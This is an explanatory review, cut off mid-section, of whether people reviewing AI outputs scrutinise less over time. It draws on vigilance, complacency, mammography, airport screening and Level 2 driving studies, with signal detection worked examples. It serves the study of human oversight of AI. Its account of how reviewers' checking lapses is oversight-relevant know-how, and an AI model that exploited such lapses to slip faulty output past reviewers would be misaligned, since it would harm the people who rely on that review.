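# Human review of AI outputs over time: does scrutiny decline as reviewers grow used to a system?

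## What it means for review to degrade, and how it can be measured

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before it takes effect. For example, a clerk at an insurance company might read a hundred AI-drafted letters to customers a day and send each one or hold it back. In the first week, the clerk checks every sum against the policy. By the third month, most drafts have turned out fine, and the clerk approves nearly all of them. The question is whether the clerk still catches the bad ones and, more generally, whether people check an AI system less well after an hour, a month or a year of using it.

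Radiologists who read scans already marked by software do a similar job, as do programmers who review code from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction). In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against harm from AI. They judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, rather than by whether a reviewer is present. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, points out that researchers know little about how the quality of oversight changes during ongoing use. A user can keep approving outputs while paying only superficial attention, and the log of approvals will look the same.

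### Four processes with different clocks

At least four processes can make checking worse. Discussions of AI oversight often treat them as one, though they have different causes and work over very different lengths of time.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in the detection of rare signals during a single session of watching. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research, beginning with the psychologist N. H. Mackworth's 1948 report that watchers missed more and more brief targets. The decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Some newer laboratory tasks bring on the decrement within three minutes. It therefore develops over minutes to hours, and would not by itself carry over from one day to the next. Long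 sessions do not always produce a decline, and a study of a million mammograms found no loss of detection within a session.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated prompt or warning. It depends more on the number of repetitions than on the hours that pass. A 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, rules out tired senses and tired muscles as the cause, because habituation is a simple form of learning. If a clerk's software asks "Have you checked this letter?" before every dispatch, the clerk soon stops reading the question. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure, then fell further. Changes in behavior tend to appear over dozens of exposures. Rest only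 partly restores the response. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked brain activity and eye movements over a working week and found that attention to the warnings recovered somewhat overnight but still declined across the five days.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find broad agreement on three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. A complacent person may be fully alert, but their attention has shifted, usually to other work. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues review, people doing several tasks became most complacent when their automated aid was highly and constantly reliable,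 while its reliability made no difference to the complacency of people doing a single task. Because complacency develops as a system builds a track record, it takes days to months to develop in ordinary work. At the extreme, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of any failure.

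Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do or judge a task unaided after long use of a system that does it. It takes months to years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to Bainbridge's "irony of automation" of 1983: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, and the less prepared that operator is when the system fails. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people gradually lose the skills they would need to take over. A clerk who has not worked out a settlement by hand for two years may look at a wrong figure with full attention and see nothing amiss, and no rest break will cure that. Mitchell and colleagues go as far as to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, though, and much of the evidence it gathers concerns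 the thinking skills of people who use AI, which is some distance from the catch rate of people who review it. (The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer stops.)

Automation bias means following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it takes no time to develop. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, repeats the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two errors. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the system. Doctors show the bias when they accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, and according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*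 attributes the bias to the mere presence of an automated system, possibly because agreeing takes the least mental effort.

The clerk can therefore have automation bias on the first morning. A catch rate of 50% in the third month is poor, but it shows degradation only if the rate was higher in the first week. An experiment that tests reviewers once can measure how good they are at that moment, but not whether they are getting worse.

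### The ability to see a fault and the readiness to object

A measured fall in the catch rate can mean more than one thing. Researchers usually separate the possibilities with signal detection theory, which entered vigilance research in the early 1960s. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs, and *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains plainly how it works.

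Each letter contains some evidence of a fault, such as an odd sum, a missing clause, or a name that does not match. Faulty letters contain more of it on average, but some sound letters look odd and some faulty ones look clean. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average amounts of evidence in faulty and sound letters. The criterion (c) is the amount of evidence at which the clerk decides to hold a letter back. Holding back a faulty letter is a hit, letting it go out is a miss, and holding back a sound letter is a false alarm.

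If H is the share of faulty letters stopped and F the share of sound letters stopped, then under the standard assumption of two bell curves of equal width

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose the clerk at first stops 80% of faulty letters and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.1 and a c of 0.2. Months later the clerk stops only 60% of the faulty letters. Perhaps the clerk can tell good from bad as well as ever and has merely become more reluctant to object. In that case false alarms fall too, to about 3%. If the clerk has instead become worse at telling them apart, with c unchanged, false alarms rise to about 24%. The same drop in the catch rate comes with opposite movements in the other number.

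The observer may also stop looking at some items, a possibility that Klein and Feltmate trace back to a 1963 paper. A clerk who reads three letters out of four as well as before and sends the fourth unread will stop 60% of the faulty letters and 7.5% of the sound ones. This is partial rubber-stamping, or approving some letters without examining them. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, as if both ability and threshold had shifted, though neither has changed for the letters the clerk actually reads.

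Distinguishing a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity requires a reasonable number of false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that when reviewers almost never stop a sound output, a stricter criterion cannot push false alarms any lower, so it looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. Vigilance researchers have argued about the two explanations since 1963, when two of the earliest experiments to use signal detection theory reached opposite conclusions. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds that the field still relies too heavily on hit rates. The distinction matters in practice because clearer instructions about when to object might correct a criterion that has become too strict, but they will do little for a reviewer who can no longer see the fault.

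### Why the approval rate cannot show degradation

Most workplaces do not know their reviewers' catch rate, because nobody has established which outputs were faulty. What they have is the approval rate, the share of all outputs that a reviewer lets through. Suppose that of 100 letters 20 are faulty, and that the clerk stops 16 of them and never stops a sound one. The approval rate is 84%. Some months later it is 96%. Two quite different histories fit:

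| | Faulty | Stopped | Missed | Approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 16 | 4 | 84 | 80% |
| Later, if the system improved | 5 | 4 | 1 | 96 | 80% |
| Later, if the reviewer slackened | 20 | 4 | 16 | 96 | 20% |

The approval rate is the same in both cases, but customers receive one faulty letter in one and sixteen in the other. In a mixed case, reviewers might stop four of eight faulty letters and miss the other four. Approvals are again 96% and the catch rate has dropped to 50%, yet no more faulty letters reach customers than at the start. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their approvals of AI-written code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% over a period when the code may have improved.

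The clerk can't tell the two later cases apart any better than the employer can, because the clerk finds exactly four faults in a hundred letters in both. A reviewer who becomes less careful therefore sees what looks like evidence that the system has improved, and may become even less careful as a result.

Checking less can also be the right decision. Calibrated reliance means checking a system as much as its real error rate and the stakes justify. Suppose a careful reading costs $3 of the clerk's time, a faulty letter costs the company $50, and a careful reading catches 80% of faulty letters. When 20% of letters are faulty, each reading saves $8 on average (0.20 × 0.80 × $50), which is more than it costs. When 5% are faulty, it saves only $2, and the company would do better to have the clerk read a sample. But if a faulty letter costs $5,000, each reading saves $200 even at the 5% rate,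 so the clerk should keep reading every letter.

Merritt and colleagues accept that turning attention away from a highly reliable aid may be rational. They find it somewhat circular that some researchers infer complacency only after an error has occurred. Other researchers, they report, would compare how often a person monitors with an optimal rate. This comparison is fairer to reviewers, but calculating the optimal rate requires knowing the system's error rate and how much harm a missed error causes. Without those figures, researchers cannot tell whether reviewers have become complacent or have learned that the system is good.

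### What a decisive study would need

To find out whether review degrades, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months. Comparing new reviewers with experienced ones is not enough, because the careful ones may have been promoted or quit. The researchers would also have to know which outputs were faulty, either by planting errors among the real outputs or by having experts check everything afterwards. For some outputs, they would first have to choose a standard. Langer and colleagues note that nobody can score how well reviewers detect unfair decisions without deciding what fairness requires. Researchers would also have to record how often reviewers stop sound outputs, which signal detection theory uses to separate the ability to spot faults from a general readiness to stop outputs.

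The fault rate also has to stay constant, because it can affect how reviewers behave as well as the arithmetic in the table. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched rows of six disks for any row with one slightly larger disk. The experimenters varied the share of such rows from 2% to 36%, and hits and false alarms both rose as the share increased. So if an AI system's faults become rarer, its reviewers may start to miss faults they would once have caught. The difficulty of the faults has to stay constant too, because a reviewer who has not changed will catch a smaller share of them if the system stops making obvious mistakes and keeps making subtle ones.

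These demands conflict. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, it takes about 80 faults in each period to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence. The clerk reviews that many in four days if 20% of letters are faulty, but needs forty days if 2% are. Researchers can shorten the wait by planting more errors, but a clerk who meets a bad letter every few minutes is no longer doing the job they set out to study. Klein and Feltmate see the same tension between control and realism throughout the vigilance literature, and advise using a variety of methods rather than trusting any one alone.

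The field experiment by Vance and colleagues comes close to the required design, though it concerned phone apps, not AI. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The students had passed a quiz on the four permissions they were supposed to refuse, which included charging purchases to a credit card and deleting photos. Each student saw about 71 permission requests, and the software randomly chose which were risky. At the start, students refused 87% of the risky requests. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%.

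The experiment measured a fall in the catch rate, using known faults and the same people throughout. But three weeks is short, and anyone who read a request could recognise the danger, so it tested whether people kept reading and heeding warnings more than whether they could still judge risk well. In a survey afterwards, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, against 2.0 for the safe ones, so they still knew the difference. However, Vance and colleagues analysed only the responses to risky requests, so their figures cannot separate students who had stopped reading from students who read the warning and installed the app anyway.

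## Watching for rare signals: laboratory tasks, mammograms and baggage X-rays

Unlike the three-week app-store experiment, most research on watching covers a single shift. It began in the Second World War, when British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines and an observer watched a radar screen for the blip that meant a U-boat. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more blips the longer they watched, and submarines got past them to attack Allied ships. An air force report of 1944 put the start of the decline at 30 minutes for observers hunting submarines and 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft. The report is thin evidence, since it gives little detail about its method and omits the number of observers, as *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting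 breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) notes.

### The clock test and a modern successor

The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and he replaced the radar with a simpler device. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one equal step every second. Now and then it took a double step, which the participant had to report. There were twelve double steps in each 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

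Some participants watched for two hours without a break. Their accuracy fell by about 10% over the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to half an hour. In another version, a second board showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Warning participants to expect more signals at that point had no effect on their performance.

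Several features of the clock test made a decline likely. The double step was brief, and the watcher could neither slow the pointer nor look back. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people miss brief signals more often than lasting ones, though extending a signal beyond about four seconds adds little benefit, and that performance falls more steeply when events follow one another quickly. Faint signals can also make the decline steeper. In one experiment, detection of high-contrast targets fell from 97% to 93% after ten minutes, while detection of low-contrast ones fell from 95% to 83%. However, researchers in the 1960s found little or no decline over several hours when people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once, although these people missed many signals from the start.

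In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) built a task closer to a modern control room. Colored dots slid along marked tracks toward an object in the middle of the screen. Each dot was supposed to turn at a right angle before reaching the object, and participants had to press a button to deflect any dot that kept going. A dot took about 1.2 seconds to reach its turning point, so they had little time. In one condition, half the dots that participants had to watch failed to turn. In the other, only 6% did. Participants spent about half an hour on each condition.

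When faults were frequent, participants improved with practice, and their miss rate fell from 29% in the first block of trials to about 17%. When faults were rare, it rose from 40% to 76%. Reaction times diverged in the same way. The exact percentages for rare faults are imprecise because each block lasted under two minutes and contained only two faults, compared with sixteen in the other condition. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues warn against relying on any single block. The trend is more reliable, with good evidence of a gap between the conditions from the fourth block onward. The displays and the length of the task were otherwise alike, so the rarity of the faults, rather than general tiredness, explains why people got so much worse in one condition while improving in the other.

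A clerk reading letters from a good AI system also meets few faults, but has more than a second to spot each one.

### From test sets to the clinic

Workplace rules reflect the laboratory findings. European airports must move baggage screeners to another task after 20 minutes, and guidance for English cervical screening laboratories has called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four that had looked for it in real work. Two of these concerned radar. One was the wartime report. In the other, researchers mixed simulated aircraft into the live traffic on 16 operators' screens and found no decline.

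Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-examined six laboratory studies in which qualified readers interpreted between 27 and 100 medical images at a sitting. Over 100 chest X-rays, the share of abnormal cases that readers caught fell by 8 percentage points. Over 60 bone X-rays, that share barely changed, but false alarms fell by 27 points. The largest drop in detection was 41 points, over 100 chest CT scans. The scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not fully set their own pace, which may have contributed. Detection did not decline in the mammography studies, which had 27 or 50 cases to a sitting, and readers of the 27-case sets improved.

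It is unclear how these results apply to hospitals, because between 41% and 76% of the images in these sets were abnormal, whereas fewer than one in a hundred women who attend breast screening are found to have cancer. The readers also knew that no patient would suffer if they missed something. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) conclude in their review of the field, *Fatigue in radiology*, that radiologists' behaviour with such test sets does not carry over reliably to practice.

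A trial in the English breast screening program tested whether readers' attention fades as they work through real patients' mammograms. Two experts examine each woman's mammograms, working through a batch in the same order. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), describes the concern that if both readers tire toward the end of a batch, they will miss cancers in the same women. The screening software therefore assigned batches at random, so that the two readers went in the same direction in half of them and in opposite directions in the other half. If attention faded, readers should have found more cancers in the opposite-order batches, because each would be fresh for the cases the other read when tired.

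The odds of detecting a cancer were practically the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). However, the median batch held only 35 women, which is about 20 minutes' work at the median reading time of 36 seconds per woman. Mackworth's results give little reason to expect much decline in so short a time.

### A million mammograms

Many of the experts read several batches in a row, though, and the software recorded the time of every decision. For the 2024 study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used those time stamps to follow 360 experts through long runs of cases from 1,069,566 women. They counted a run as ending when 20 minutes passed without a decision, and analyzed runs of up to 200 women. A reader of typical speed would take two hours to read 200 cases, without a break of 20 minutes or more. The researchers also knew about many of the misses, because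 the cancer registry reported women whose cancer was found through symptoms within three years of a clear result.

Cancer detection did not change measurably over the 200 cases, but the share of women whom readers recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.24% by the 200th case. Nearly all the recalls that disappeared were false alarms. In a national program that screens two million women a year, the difference between the two rates is 28,400 recalls. The readers' average time per case also fell, from about 74 seconds to 55.

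In AI review terms, the readers' approval rate rose from 95.3% to 96.8% and they sped up by a quarter, but their catch rate did not measurably fall. A manager who saw only the approvals and review times would probably have concluded that the readers were getting careless.

The reversed batches make it possible to check whether recalls fell because the women whose images came late in a batch were healthier. When one expert read forward and the other backward, the women at the end of one expert's run were at the start of the other's. If differences between the women explained the pattern, recalls should have fallen for one expert and risen for the other. They fell for both, and so did reading times. Another possible explanation was that fast readers who seldom recall anyone also choose long sessions, and so dominate the later positions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis for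 sessions of different minimum lengths and found the same decline each time.

For cancer detection, "no change" means no statistically significant change. The estimated odds ratio for every five further cases was 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, that is a fall of about 8% in the odds of detecting a cancer, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. Cancers are rare enough that, even with a million women, the study cannot exclude a modest loss by the end of a long run. It does exclude a drop close to the size of those in the dot-monitoring task or the CT test set.

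Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think recalls fell so much while detection barely changed because the experts' threshold shifted and their ability stayed the same. They borrow a model developed to explain why people find fewer targets when targets are rare. In this model, a reader has two thresholds, one for how long to search an image before giving up and one for how suspicious a spot must look before the reader acts on it. As normal images go by, the reader expects fewer targets, searches for less time and demands stronger evidence.

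Whether readers miss more cancers when they adopt a stricter threshold depends on how strict they were to begin with. English readers begin a session by recalling almost 47 women in every thousand, of whom about eight have cancer. Many of the others have only very faint signs. When readers become slightly stricter, they first stop recalling women with such faint signs, hardly any of whom have cancer. A reader who began with a stricter threshold would already be recalling fewer of these women, and would start missing cancers sooner if the threshold rose further.

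The effect of breaks fits this account. After at least eight hours away from reading, experts started by recalling 5% of women, a little more than when shorter breaks were also counted. A rest restored the ability to catch signals in Mackworth's experiment, but in the English clinics it mainly brought back false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases at a stretch and choose their own breaks.

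### The Norwegian study

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and similar analysis of Norway's program, covered 148 radiologists, 610,104 women and 2.9 million readings. It did find a decline. After adjustment for the time of day and the day of the week, the rate of correctly flagged cancers fell 10%, from 4.0 per thousand readings at the tenth case in a batch to 3.6 at the two hundredth. That drop is well within the range consistent with the English figures, so the two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest.

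Backmann and colleagues also report the share of cancers caught and the share of healthy women correctly cleared at each point in the batch. From these it is possible to work out sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c):

| Position in the batch | Cancers caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
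| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without stayed almost the same, while their threshold for flagging one rose. A threshold shift can therefore account for the Norwegian loss too. But the radiologists still missed more cancers, 18% by the end of a very long batch compared with 11% earlier.

The Norwegian readers also read faster, which may have left them less time to spare. Their median time per case fell from 35 seconds at the tenth case to 23 at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimate that reading time accounted for 17% of the decline in detected cancers. Differences in the women's risk and in the interval between screenings complicate any comparison with England.

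Two weaknesses make the size of the Norwegian decline uncertain. First, Backmann and colleagues could count a cancer as missed only if the other reader had flagged it, so the figures exclude cancers that both readers missed. Second, radiographers or first readers had apparently sometimes pointed out suspicious images so that a colleague would look at them at once, which would explain why the first three cases in a batch yielded 7.2 cancers per thousand readings, almost twice the later rate. Backmann and colleagues left those three positions out of the adjusted analysis, but if readers had also been alerted to cases slightly later in the batch, early performance would still look better than it was.

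The reassuring English result should not be extended to every kind of scan or to a whole working day. In a study of training for a shortened form of breast MRI, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, overall accuracy tended to worsen once readers went beyond 50 scans in a batch, possibly because each scan contains more images than a mammogram. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that among ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours, major discrepancies between the first and final readings of a scan were twice as common in the last two hours as earlier in the shift (2% against 1%).

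### Airport screeners and the pace of work

Baggage screeners also search images for something rare, but they do it while passengers wait. The European 20-minute limit on continuous screening seems to derive from vigilance research like Mackworth's, not from studies of baggage. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports an 18-week study at an international airport that tested whether screeners needed the limit. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20. Together they inspected more than 436,000 images. The researchers could score detection because airport software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags.

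At a low or average workload, the long-session group's hit rate held steady as a session went on. At a high workload, the screeners kept up by deciding faster, and their hit rate fell. In an earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues review, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of the inserted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The share they missed therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. At a slower pace, the hit rate did not drop.

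However, screeners in the hour-long sessions could stop when they felt tired, so most sessions were shorter than an hour, and the average was 35 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes, which is about the longest their evidence supports.

The threshold also shifts in baggage screening. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007), in *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, had certified screeners inspect X-rays for four hours or 1,000 images. Detections and false alarms both declined from the first hour to the fourth, while the screeners' ability to tell threats from harmless objects stayed the same. Buser and colleagues favor the theory that people doing this kind of work save effort by searching faster and changing how readily they flag an item. The mammogram model gives more weight to readers' learned expectations. The two explanations are compatible,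 but the airport results on workload fit the effort-saving theory somewhat better, since busy screeners have the most effort to save.

Buser and colleagues also included the number of days since the start in their analysis, which is more relevant to reviewing over months. Over the four months, the hit rate of the group with long sessions rose, while that of the control group showed no such increase. The same professionals, doing their normal job with fictional weapons as known faults in the stream, did not get worse. However, they received feedback on each fictional weapon, which most reviewers of AI outputs never get.

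### When a machine does the first check

The radiologists and the screeners searched the images themselves. The analysis of English mammograms used only the first reader's decisions, so nobody had yet offered an opinion on the case. A reviewer of AI outputs usually starts with an answer and has to decide how far to trust the system that produced it.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency about automation affects people's checking. Forty participants completed four half-hour sessions on a PC-based flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either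 high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changeable one. People kept checking only when the machine's performance varied, perhaps because each period of poor performance gave them a new reason to look.

When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, the effect disappeared, and participants caught the failures very efficiently. This differs from the problem in the clock test, where people's performance declined even though they had nothing else to do. Eye-tracking studies reviewed by Merritt and colleagues also suggest that attention shifts away from the automated system, since operators who missed its errors had spent less time looking at its display. Two research teams moved the display to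 the middle of the screen, but this did not help.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem. The skill and dedication of the English mammogram readers would therefore not guarantee that they stayed vigilant if they were checking a reliable machine's results between other duties.

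### What carries over to reviewing AI

How far these results apply to AI review depends on the job. A clerk reading AI-drafted letters is in some ways better off than Mackworth's participants, because the letter stays on the screen and the clerk can reread a doubtful sentence. If the clerk also controls the pace and the breaks, there is little reason to expect a steep decline within a morning. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think their findings are most likely to extend to self-paced radiology and pathology work, and caution against assuming the same elsewhere. Someone who watches an AI agent act live, and must intervene before an action takes effect, has a task more like Mackworth's clock test.

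If the clerk has a quota, the airport results are the better guide. If the clerk must also answer a telephone and attend to a second program, the job starts to resemble the flight simulator. Many employers introduce AI so that their staff can do other things at the same time, which is the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency.

The English data also cannot show whether years of reading mostly normal images had already made the experts less vigilant, because they only compare how the same people read at the start and end of a session. The program required each of them to read the images of at least 5,000 women a year. If this had reduced their vigilance, it would have affected the first case and the two-hundredth equally. The curve within a session would still be flat, however many mammograms were included. Participants in the simulator experiment used the automated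 routine for only two hours in total, so neither study can settle what happens to people who work beside a reliable AI system for months. The airport study did last for months, but its screeners had no automated verdict to rely on.

AI can make faults more or less common among the items a reviewer sees. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton consider a system that filters out the plainly normal scans and leaves the rest to radiologists. The remaining cases would be harder and perhaps more tiring, but a larger share would be abnormal, which should help radiologists find the abnormalities. An AI system that drafts letters or writes code has the opposite effect as it improves. Its output contains fewer faults, so its reviewers are in a similar position to the people in the dot-monitoring experiment who met a fault only one time in sixteen.

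## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

Studies of partly automated cars come closer to long-term supervision than the flight-simulator and airport studies do, because researchers have filmed the same drivers supervising one automated system for weeks.

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car in front, with lane centering, which steers. Together they can handle most highway driving, but not every road or hazard, so the driver must keep watching and take over at once when something goes wrong. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). The driver's job resembles that of someone watching an AI agent act live, because errors are rare and there may be only seconds to stop one.

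### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied drivers of partly automated cars. Ten volunteers from the Boston area drove a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist for four weeks, using it as they would their own car. Cameras filmed the drivers.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or adjusting the console controls, as they were at the start. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start. These are corrected figures, which IIHS produced by recoding all the Volvo footage after it found errors in the original video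 coding.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) re-analyzed data from the same ten drivers and reports that, with Pilot Assist on, they had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. The odds of having both hands off rose about tenfold from the first half of the month to the second (95% confidence interval 3 to 33), but the behavior was still uncommon. The paper gives a ratio of 17 only for the comparison between automated and manual driving in the second half.

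Reagan and colleagues also studied two groups, of 10 and 9 drivers, who used the same cars after software updates. The first update kept the lane centering active on more stretches of road, and the second made the warning to hold the wheel more urgent. According to Volvo, the updates also let drivers steer more without switching the system off, to keep them active. The table shows the share of highway time that drivers spent on activities that needed their eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

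| Group | Automation on, weeks 1–2 | Automation on, weeks 3–4 | Driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | Driving by hand, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, drivers in the first two groups were more careful with the automation on than when driving manually. By the second half of the month, this extra caution had disappeared and their side activities had more than tripled. The first group ended up only slightly more distracted than when driving manually, while the second was more than twice as distracted. The third group spent about a third of its automated driving time on other activities throughout. Drivers in the first group handled their phones more and let go of the wheel, while those in the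 second almost never let go but ate or groomed themselves.

These percentages rest on very little driving. Volunteers chose when to use Pilot Assist, and the first two groups seldom used it. For the last two weeks, the analyzed footage contains one hour of automated driving by the first group and about 36 minutes by the second, which is less than four minutes a driver. One driver's behavior on a single trip could therefore shift the percentages noticeably. For the first group, the confidence interval for the overall rise in distraction just includes no change (odds ratio 3.3, interval 0.96 to 11.2). The second group's interval excludes no change but is very wide (odds ratio 4.4, interval 1.2 to 15.8).

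Part of the rise may also come from a change in who was using the system. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then stopped using it. If so, bolder drivers make up more of the later footage, and average distraction would rise even if no driver had become less careful.

The third group may not have started out distracted, either. Its nine drivers did far more highway driving and used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first two weeks. That is two hours each, about seven times as much as the average driver in the other groups used it in the whole month. Their caution may have worn off within days, too quickly for a comparison of two-week periods to show. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that frequent driving on roads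 where the system works well may have sped up the change. But the cause remains uncertain because the researchers also changed the training between groups. The first two groups heard mostly about how the system worked and its limits, and the third about its benefits.

### Getting used to the automation or to the car

Volunteers who borrow a car have to get used to the car and the cameras as well as the automation. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) reports a study designed so that it could separate these effects. Thirty commuters in the Salt Lake City area each drove one of five partly automated models for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, they had to drive without automation.

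Such a day is a fairer comparison than the times when drivers choose to switch the automation off. Drivers tend to switch it off in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, when they are probably also less inclined to pick up a phone. The Volvo trials relied on the weaker comparison.

Cooper and colleagues found that drivers used their phones more as the weeks went by, both on days with automation and on days without it. Listening to the radio was the only side activity that was significantly more common with automation on than on the days without it. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, and this alone may explain why it seemed to increase. The volunteers knew that a camera was filming them, so they may have been more careful at first.

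The cars' warnings also became more frequent over time. In most of the models, a warning meant the driver had not put enough force on the steering wheel. Some drivers received several warnings a minute and treated them as a nuisance to silence with a touch of the wheel. Drivers therefore supervised more loosely in this respect, although automation does not seem to have caused the growth in phone use. With only 30 drivers and two days of video coded per week, the study could have missed a modest effect of automation on distraction.

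None of these trials measured how many hazards drivers missed. A driver who eats a sandwich on an empty, straight highway may have judged correctly that the road needs little attention for the next few seconds, which would be calibrated reliance. Cooper and colleagues found that drivers used automation less in difficult conditions, which gives this view some support. But a hazard can appear while the driver is looking down. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which drivers turned to other tasks and then did not recover when the automation suddenly failed, despite instructions to stay alert for a failure. Reagan and colleagues still consider it unclear whether people drive more safely with partial automation or without it.

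### Learning to satisfy the attention reminder

Most partly automated cars monitor the driver. They cannot detect attention directly, so they measure signs of it, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze. At the time of the next trial, Tesla's Autopilot measured force on the wheel. If the driver applied none for a while, a message on the central screen asked for a slight turn of the wheel and a blue light flashed. If the driver did not respond, red icons and beeps followed. If that failed too, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

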